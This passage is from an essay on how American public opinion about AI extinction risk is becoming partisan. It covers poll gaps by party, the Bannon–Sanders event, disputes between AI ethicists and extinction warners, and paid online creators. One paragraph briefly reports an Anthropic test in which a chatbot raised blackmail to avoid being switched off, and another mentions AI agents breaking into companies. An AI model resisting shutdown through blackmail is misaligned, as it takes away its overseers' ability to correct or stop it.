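*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) supports the wider point that leaders created much of this division. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but their doubts about evolution were unrelated to how closely they followed it. If conservatives simply disliked science, following the news should have mattered equally little in both cases. Opinion on extinction from AI looks more like the climate case, since few people grew up with a settled belief about it.

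A messenger from the other party can lower concern by more than a messenger from one's own party raises it, because the first may reach far more people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 Republicans hear a conservative warn about AI, and the share of them who are worried rises by 10 percentage points, or 10 people. A famous Democrat gives the same warning to 700 of the 1,000, and 3 in every 100 listeners, or 21 people, stop worrying. Together the two warnings leave 11 fewer Republicans worried, even though the conservative's effect per listener was more than three times as large.

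A source experiment can't detect this, because every messenger in it reaches the same number of people. An advertising campaign comes closer, but people in those two districts also kept seeing national news.

Statements of expert consensus also have less effect once an issue has become political. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports an experiment in which party identity limited the effect of a consensus statement mainly among highly knowledgeable Republicans. Politicisation reduced its effect more widely, among nearly all partisans, including Democrats.

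Democrats also react to the other party's politicians, just as a Democratic messenger repelled Republicans on climate. Trump is the most visible politician on AI, so his "hoax" posts may worry Democrats as much as they reassure Republicans. That possibility fits the YouGov surveys, in which concern that AI could end humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives. Trump's posts of September 2026 can't explain a rise that began years earlier, but his long enthusiasm for the AI industry might explain some of it.

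### How far apart the parties are

Republicans and Democrats can disagree about AI a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the question.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is in the top two of five risk levels for society | 48.7% | 47.0% | 2 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
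| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |

The table is weak evidence that the parties diverged within a year, because each pollster asked a different question and almost nobody opposes "safety." The 22-point gap on regulation already existed in the summer, before Trump called anything about AI a hoax, and Republicans have long been warier of regulation in general.

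The gap on extinction is more worrying for anyone who wants to keep the issue out of party politics, because the question is about the danger, not what government should do. The Pulse of NH reports that independents were in between, at 34%. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and eliminating many jobs, so Republicans haven't become relaxed about AI in general.

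In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to attach great importance to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China.

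Agreement seems to break down over China. In a Politico poll from September, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, also from September, a large majority preferred developing AI safely to staying ahead of other countries. The two polls are hard to compare, because respondents who were asked about developing AI "safely" weren't told how much of the lead they would be giving up.

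Bannon has one advantage over a computer scientist, which is that he can answer the objection about China in a way a nationalist might accept. He would curb the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge between the United States and China and remove Chinese citizens from American labs. The proposal is harsh and would not slow a Chinese lab that already had what it needed, but it at least addresses voters' worry about losing to China.

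Trump's cue had not yet persuaded most Republicans a day or two after the first "hoax" posts, according to *Trump and AI*. In its survey, 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and another 42% weren't sure. Either a party cue or a conservative who warns about AI could still sway those undecided Republicans.

### An earlier gap that narrowed

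Party gaps on AI can also narrow. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of Republican officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, and the share of Democrats from 75% to 84%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16.

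Democratic officials supported most of the policies more than Republican officials did, but the two groups held similar views about most of AI's risks and benefits. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. Local officials also follow politics more closely than most voters, so their views may not be representative.

The timing is still suggestive. Republican officials had become more supportive of regulation by the time the second survey ended in June 2023, before President Biden, a Democrat, signed his executive order on AI that October.

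### Bannon and Sanders on the same stage

On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump's posts, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, which nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy also spoke, as did the head of a teachers' union, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal.

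Such an event could slow a partisan split by giving each side's voters a reason to think that people like them worry about AI. A Republican who has heard only that AI fears are a liberal hoax would learn that Bannon shares them. People who see both men together would also be less likely to suspect either of seeking party advantage, which should make the shared part of their message more believable.

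Sanders and Bannon agree that the companies are dangerous and can't be trusted, but they agree on fairly little else. Sanders wants a permanent legal ban on superintelligence and binding international rules, and hoped Trump would negotiate a pause with China. Bannon wants executive action and curbs on dealings with China. "We're not doomers," he told the audience. Someone who listened to both speeches could still have no idea what to support.

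The two men's influence may also be unequal. If Republicans mostly hear about Sanders, the event could do the harm that Merkley and Stecula describe. RedState's *A Few Stray 'Terminators' Are Worth Blocking Leftists* (2026) is a small example. The article moves from Jacob Coxon's resignation to Sanders' bill, says the bill might look reasonable at first, and then objects to its harsh penalties. It also repeats suspicions that AI companies want regulation to shut out competitors. A conservative reader sees the warning together with a socialist's remedy, under a headline implying that leftists are the greater threat.

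Reporters found the pairing newsworthy. Scripps News wrote of "rare common ground", and CBS News titled its report *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026). The novelty brings attention, but two opponents stop being news if they appear together often enough to persuade people that the issue belongs to neither party.

Three weeks later the AP-NORC poll found the gap of about 25 points on the speed of AI. The gap might have been wider without the event, and it was a single afternoon competing with a president's message, so the poll doesn't show that the event failed. Joint appearances probably do more to give politicians cover than to change voters' minds. A Republican senator who wants to support a safety bill can point to Bannon and Blackburn, even if nobody in his state watched them.

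An experiment could test the effect on voters fairly cheaply by showing Republicans the same warning attributed to Bannon, to Sanders, to both or to no one. If the joint version worried them less than Bannon's alone, Sanders' presence would be weakening the warning for that audience, and organisers would do better to have the two speak at separate events.

### After the midterms

In mid-September neither party had a clear advantage on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on which party voters trusted to handle it (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage and found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted regulation. The results may differ because of whom the pollsters reached and how they asked, rather than because opinion changed.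 In October about four in ten Americans told the Associated Press and NORC that they trusted neither party on AI.

Democrats then won the November midterms decisively, and some concluded that AI was now their issue. The Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that had spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, announced it would spend another $1.1 million studying how to talk to voters about AI. Rob Flaherty, one of its founders, said the issue had been "a jump ball" at the start of the campaign and that Trump had since handed Democrats the lead. He has an interest in saying so, and voters had many other reasons to vote against the president's party.

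His colleagues also said that voters of both parties want AI regulated. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents likewise oppose building data centres nearby, as the director of the UMass Poll told Desjardins, Midura and Adams in *Despite political divide, Americans often 'speak in one voice'*.

The climate evidence suggests that Democrats could lose that agreement by campaigning on it, because advertisements in which they promise to rein in AI also signal to Republicans that regulation is a Democratic cause. Advocates of regulation may therefore have to choose between working with the party most willing to pass a law and keeping the broad support that would help the law survive the next change of government.

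Republicans still have prominent politicians who disagree with the party's leader on AI and have not suffered for it at the polls, whereas they had few such politicians on climate. The most notable is Florida governor Ron DeSantis, who has distanced himself from Trump's support for the AI industry and whom many expect to run for president in 2028. If he makes AI a theme of a Republican primary, millions of Republicans will hear the case for limits from someone asking for their vote. If he then loses badly, other Republicans may see his defeat as a warning, like Bob Inglis's.

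## AI ethicists who warn about different harms

Some fierce critics of the AI industry reject warnings about extinction. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI". Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, host a podcast that mocks inflated claims about AI. Bender and Hanna (2026) called the panel part of Sanders' "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*.

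Bender and Hanna are AI ethicists, a loose term for researchers who study what AI does to people now. Ethicists warn that AI systems discriminate, make surveillance easier, threaten people's jobs and give a few companies too much power. Even when they reject talk of extinction, they are still warning the public about AI.

### The case against extinction warnings

Timnit Gebru, the best-known of these critics, showed in an early study that facial recognition made far more errors on women of colour than on white men. She later co-led Google's ethical AI team but lost that job in 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned, according to taz's *Alternativer Nobelpreis*. The dispute was over a paper on the financial costs and environmental impact of large language models and their tendency to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). Whichever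 account is right, she lost a senior post over her warning, which is good evidence that she meant it.

Gebru now argues that extinction warnings serve the people who give them. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says lab leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She thinks they also lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. In Duran's interview with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she interprets lab leaders' mixture of hope and doom as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

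Parts of this argument are hard to test. Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had played up the danger ahead of their planned share sales, and also that they were using the danger as an excuse not to go ahead with the sales. If both selling shares and not selling them fit the theory, neither is evidence for it. The theory also fits lab leaders better than it fits Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt" (International Business Times).

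Margaret Mitchell criticized Geoffrey Hinton in particular. Google forced her out of its ethics team soon after Gebru left. When Hinton retired in 2023 and began to warn about AI, Mitchell told O'Brien she was upset that he hadn't spoken up during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She said discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography were already hurting people, and "he's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off".

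This is a fair criticism of Hinton as a messenger. If he stayed quiet about harms that his own colleagues were documenting, listeners have less reason to assume he would report every danger he knew of. But the criticism is not evidence about whether AI could escape human control.

### The reply

The simplest reply to the ethicists is that people can worry about both kinds of harm. Yoshua Bengio had voiced concern for years about biased data, lost jobs and automated weapons before he joined Hinton in warning about more capable systems. He told O'Brien that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious. Mitchell's complaint therefore doesn't apply to everyone who warns about extinction.

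Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge, makes a more ambitious argument in *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

1. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. Extinction would be about as bad as a disaster can be, so even a small chance of it deserves attention.
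3. Some leading AI scientists think the chance is well above tiny.
4. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside therefore needs a much stronger case than anyone who wants to take it seriously.

He suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and nobody claims to know that AI is that safe.

Price anticipates the objection that his rule would let anyone stop anything by inventing a big enough catastrophe. He answers that people should apply the rule only when experts raise the concern, and that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. An ethicist could still object that those estimates are guesses. Price's argument also supports giving extinction some attention but doesn't establish how much, and harms that are certain and already under way have a strong claim to attention too. The argument also doesn't resolve Gebru's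 worry about who gains power when governments act on the warning.

### Testing the claim of distraction

Many ethicists also say that extinction warnings distract from harm AI is already doing. Bender and Hanna argued this in Scientific American in 2023. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN in 2026 that talk of hypothetical machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from discrimination and concentrated power.

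Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines differed in content but not tone.

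Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none.

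| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction claim predicts. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and chance alone would produce three or four "significant" results among them at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 was still significant, and the −0.42 narrowly missed the threshold.

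The drop of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for the ethicists' claim. It didn't recur in June, but the June study wasn't an exact repeat, because half the May sample was British and the whole June sample was American. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. The experiments make a large distraction unlikely but don't rule out a slight one.

In the June study, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. People may simply pay more attention to immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and report that concern rises when a message is about harms close to home, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. Several of these researchers work for groups that run campaigns. The harms in their messages are also not quite the ones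 that Gebru and Mitchell emphasise.

### Worry and attention

Climate researchers had considered a similar distraction long before. Elke Weber, one of Attari's co-authors, argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so they worry less about the climate when something else, such as a recession, frightens them. The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of this idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco, Weber and others later found that the pandemic reduced attention to climate change, although worry about it did not fall.

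Hoes and Gilardi judged distraction by the ratings people gave just after reading the headlines. Those ratings measure worry, not how much attention newspapers and Congress give an issue. A person can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but a newspaper has one front page and a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings. Extinction warnings could therefore push discrimination off the agenda even if no voter cared any less about it.

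A House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic concerns about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee accepted that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out.

In November 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more AI engineers and scientists would have to warn about catastrophe before Congress acted. She called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said reining in the most advanced labs must be "our top priority" (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). This looks like the competition the ethicists fear, because a legislature can have only one top priority. But Gebru also wants limits on those labs, and a law that made them open their records could help her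 cause as much as Hinton's.

To test the claim properly, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and articles about discrimination by AI before and after a surge in extinction warnings, such as the one that followed Coxon's resignation. Even if the counts fell, the cause would be hard to identify, because that surge coincided with news of AI agents breaking into companies. One supporter of extinction warnings concludes in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that Hoes and Gilardi have disproved the distraction claim. That is nearly right for readers' opinions over a few minutes, but Hoes and Gilardi did not measure news coverage or legislation.

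### What AI researchers worry about most

Hinton and Gebru are both famous, and perhaps neither is typical of the field. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
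|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentrated power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

More researchers named hype than existential risk, which supports Gebru. Her own subjects (jobs, bias, privacy, concentrated power and inequality) add up to 23%, compared with 7% for Hinton's (existential risk and alignment). Both totals may be slightly too high, because one answer could count in up to three categories. The two most common answers were about people using AI badly, which was also the public's greater fear in the Quinnipiac and CBS polls.

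The researchers were also more cheerful than either Hinton or Gebru. Some 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

These answers are consistent with the AI Impacts survey, in which about half of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at 10% or more. A researcher who believes that may still name misinformation first, because it is already happening. Asking for a single worry shows what comes to mind first, but not how many people have other worries too. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because it treats them as able to foresee things they can't.

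The 2024 survey also has weaknesses. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so it provides little evidence about staff at the leading labs. Respondents also answered two years before the break-ins of 2026, and more of them might name loss of control now. Finally, 81% of respondents were men, and 4% of men named bias, compared with 8% of women. A field with more women would probably be somewhat closer to Gebru's position.

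### When credible experts dispute each other's warnings

The climate experiments tested dissent about whether a problem existed, whereas Gebru and Hinton disagree mainly about which danger comes first and how likely the distant one is. Both think companies are building AI recklessly.

Gebru says she asked Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk replied that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could. He was talking about what could kill everyone, while she seems to have been asking what people should fear most.

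Climate science has few disputes of this kind. A scientist who studies heatwaves may compete for funds with one who studies sea levels, but rarely dismisses the other's warnings as marketing. The nearest parallel is probably the argument over whether to spend money on cutting emissions or adapting to a warmer climate, but both sides accept that the planet is warming.

A listener's conclusion should depend on whether the experts only warn about different harms or also deny each other's warnings. In the earlier invented example, a disinterested messenger's warning raises the listener's estimate of a danger from 10% to 31%. If one such expert warns about losing control of AI and another warns about discrimination on a massive scale, the listener should put each danger at 31%. Suppose the second expert also calls the first danger imaginary, and this denial is as informative as the first expert's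 warning. The estimate for losing control then returns to 10%, while the estimate for discrimination stays at 31%.

The actual dispute is roughly this one-sided. Bengio and Price accept that the harms ethicists warn about are real, whereas Gebru rejects the risk of extinction, so a listener who trusts everyone equally should become less worried about extinction and stay just as worried about discrimination. How far the listener should lower their estimate of extinction risk depends on why Gebru rejects it. She knows the flaws of language models very well, which is relevant to how soon they might outsmart anyone. Her account of the companies' motives is a reason to trust lab leaders less, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal.

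The four critics' agreement also counts for less than four independent opinions would. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell wrote the disputed Google paper together, and Hanna joined the research institute that Gebru founded. Agreement among Anthropic employees who all worried about AI before they were hired counts for less in the same way.

Real audiences may not reason this carefully. Some may decide that if the experts can't agree, nobody knows anything, and stop listening to both. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines and not the person warning, so their study doesn't show how people respond to an ethicist, or to an ethicist and someone like Hinton contradicting each other. A useful experiment would compare the two dismissing each other with each saying that the danger the other warns about is also real.

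The dispute is already useful to people who want neither group to succeed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, also calls Anthropic's warnings regulatory capture, according to a September 2026 interview broadcast by TPT. Gebru makes that charge because she wants courts to hold the companies liable, while the administration Sacks advises has resisted new limits on them. Someone who hears only the accusation could easily conclude that the companies should be left alone.

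## Activists, authors and paid online creators

Hinton and Gebru disagree about what to fear, but both became known as researchers at universities and at Google. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work instead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads as president. In 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about how AI far more capable than people could wipe them out.

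They avoid the two main charges against lab leaders. They don't build the technology, so nobody can call them hypocrites, and they have no AI model to advertise, although they do have a book to sell. But their warning surprises nobody who has heard of them. Yudkowsky has argued along these lines for most of his career, so a sceptical listener may think he is sincere and still suspect a knowledge bias.

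Protest groups such as PauseAI, which wants a halt to work on the most powerful systems, have the same difficulty and are less well known. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) describes a rally of about 20 people in Ottawa in October 2023, one of a handful around the world that day calling for a ban on superintelligent AI.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after. It included a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

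About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so it could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

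| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers and experts had given similar estimates beforehand, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, which fits the wider finding that people with no settled view are the easiest to persuade. The experts had presumably heard most of Soares' case already. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing. But the experts' decline comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

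The study had no control group. Some people might have given a higher number because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they felt they ought to after listening to a speaker who cared about it. Having a second group hear the same case from someone else would have helped to separate the effect of Soares from the effect of his argument. Without that comparison, the results reflect the whole evening and can't show how much the messenger mattered.

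The audience was also unrepresentative of the public. They had chosen to hear a talk about human extinction, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Nobody contacted them again, so we don't know how long the change lasted.

Soares and Kestin wrote the study and also took part in the event, Soares as the speaker and Kestin as the moderator. Each therefore had a reason to hope that the evening would have an effect. The answers were anonymous, but the two chose what to measure and what to emphasise. They list several limitations, including social pressure and the self-selected audience, but not Soares' double role, the missing control group or the lack of a follow-up.

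### Buying an audience

Some campaigners now pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

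Other groups fund creators for longer. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made was about AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs rather than extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, talks about AI and work to a TikTok audience that is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. She doubts that these viewers would otherwise hear from AI safety campaigners, and they may well see her as one of their own.

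A large audience can make up for very weak persuasion. If everyone who attended at Harvard responded like the 89 who completed both surveys, about 59 people left with a higher estimate. The SciShow episode would match that if it raised the estimate of one viewer in 30,000. But its view count doesn't show whether it persuaded even that many, because views can include people who gave up after a minute and people who watched to the end and disagreed.

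Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, told The Inquirer about a video he made on an Anthropic test in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to avoid being switched off. Hardly anyone watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. If he changed only the title, the video reached more people without becoming more persuasive. A viewer who clicked on "murder" and found a laboratory test might be warier of the next warning.

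### When viewers learn who paid

A paid creator may not believe the warning. Hank Green, the best-known host of SciShow, said in a statement about the sponsorship that he takes a range of views on AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He has also interviewed Soares or Yudkowsky, and critics of AI hype, without a sponsor.

Viewers have the same reason to doubt a paid creator as they do to doubt a lab leader with a commercial interest, and in both cases the doubt can remove most of a warning's effect. That doubt applies only to claims viewers must take on the creator's word, so an argument or experiment they can check is worth just as much whoever paid for the video.

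It probably also matters when viewers find out about a sponsor. If a creator names the sponsor at the start, viewers can take that into account and haven't been misled. If they learn of the payment months later from an opponent, they may feel deceived, and deception was what people most resented about hypocrites in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues. They may also start to doubt creators who were never paid, since they can't tell which ones were. This case for early disclosure is an inference from research on other kinds of messenger.

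ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discussed their sponsorship openly with The Inquirer. Other offers may be less open. Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube following, said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her money to say that AI would destroy humanity. 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary hostile to both sides of the debate, reports that the firm wouldn't say who was paying and had scripted everything, including how frightened she should look. She refused the offer. Without the client's name, nobody can tell whether a campaign group was behind it, or which one.

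The AI industry's supporters also pay creators. Build American AI, a non-profit linked to a political fund backed by technology investors and executives, paid for posts praising American AI and then for posts warning about China. Some were labelled as advertising but didn't always make clear who had paid for them, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* estimates that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles on X, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts didn't mention a sponsor. Model Republic, which belongs to a watchdog critical of AI companies, inferred many of the payments from patterns in the posts.

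### The charge that a few donors pay for the alarm

Brownell calls the open letters of 2023 part of a "coordinated and well-funded global effort". Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had funded both the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement that May. It also funded university researchers, and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University told Brownell that the money had probably influenced what some junior academics chose to study.

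Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed the first letter because he worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data. In May the Future of Life Institute emailed him with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", asking him to sign the extinction statement, and he declined. He hadn't known that the two organisations shared a funder, and thought the connection deserved more scrutiny. His story is also a reason to interpret signatures carefully. Some people may have signed the extinction statement because of the names already on it, and others signed the first letter without fearing extinction.

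The Future of Life Institute replied that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Yoshua Bengio said he wasn't affiliated with either organisation. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who spoke at the Ottawa rally, had received two grants worth $104,000 from a fund that Open Philanthropy supports. He told Brownell it was "entirely valid to question the motives of people", but said most of the people he had met in the movement were "well-meaning nerds".

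L'Allié came to AI from climate politics after he began reading about the subject in 2015, seven years before the grants. That order is probably common. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so their money does more to explain why there are so many warnings than why any one person gives one. The charge is stronger as an objection to treating the number of people who warn as evidence. Ten groups with the same donor aren't ten independent sources, just as a second messenger who repeats the first adds nothing.

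Critics also suspect that the warnings are meant to help Anthropic, because Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety work, were early investors in the company. That seems unlikely in ControlAI's case, because the ban it wants would stop Anthropic from building what its investors are paying for. Daniel Kokotajlo rejects the idea that campaigners want to help the labs, but told The Inquirer that many of them risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. If he is right, donors may have more influence on the remedies campaigners propose than on how dangerous they say AI is.

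### Whether radicals help or harm their allies

Activists may also affect how the public sees everyone else who warns about AI risk. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank could make moderates seem reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Extreme protest usually reduces support for the protesters. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements* reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Blocking traffic, damaging property and using inflammatory rhetoric are effective at attracting publicity, but people who read about extreme tactics identified less with the movement and supported it less. Activists were willing to use such tactics because they expected the tactics to win support.

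*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested how a movement's radical faction affects support for its moderate one. In the second of two experiments, 1,656 Americans read about a group called Climate Action Today, whose goals and tactics the researchers randomly varied. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, and rated their support for it from 0 to 100.

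| What Climate Action Today wanted | Support for the moderates when it marched peacefully | Support for the moderates when it damaged property and threw stones at cars |
|---|---|---|
| Phase out fossil fuels over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all fossil fuel use within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about 4 points on average, while radical demands raised it by about half a point, which could easily be chance. The first experiment, in which 1,116 people read about animal rights groups, also found that radical tactics increased support for the moderates but radical demands didn't. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements. Radical tactics neither reduced nor increased support for climate policy.

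Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast more likely. Social Change Lab, a research group, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. It surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil activists spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. This support tended to rise most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most.

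The UN climate summit took place at the same time and could have caused some of the rise. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil wasn't associated with more support for climate policies, and there were weak signs that it pushed supporters and sceptics further apart. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the finding in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Brent Simpson had also led the original experiments, so this is weaker evidence than a test by an unconnected team.

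Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two such tests, again varying tactics but not demands. A violent flank increased support for the moderates in Britain, while in the United States the contrast mainly reduced support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which extreme protests reduced support for the activists but did not detectably harm the wider climate movement.

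Real movements sometimes fare worse. A 2025 review of this research, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radicals can help or harm moderates, and suggested that harm is more likely when the radicals are violent. In Germany, newspapers mostly covered the group Last Generation's road blockades as extremism and crime, and the researcher Hendrik Meyer thinks the results there were rather negative.

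Many people also hear about a single protest without any moderate group to compare it with. *Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,907 people in Britain each read one news report about climate activists and then decided whether to give some of their earnings to a climate charity. Participants gave slightly less after hostile coverage than after neutral coverage, though the difference may be due to chance. Further analysis suggested that people who read neutral reports of radical tactics found them less acceptable, and that those who found the activists less acceptable gave less.

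### Who the moderates are on AI

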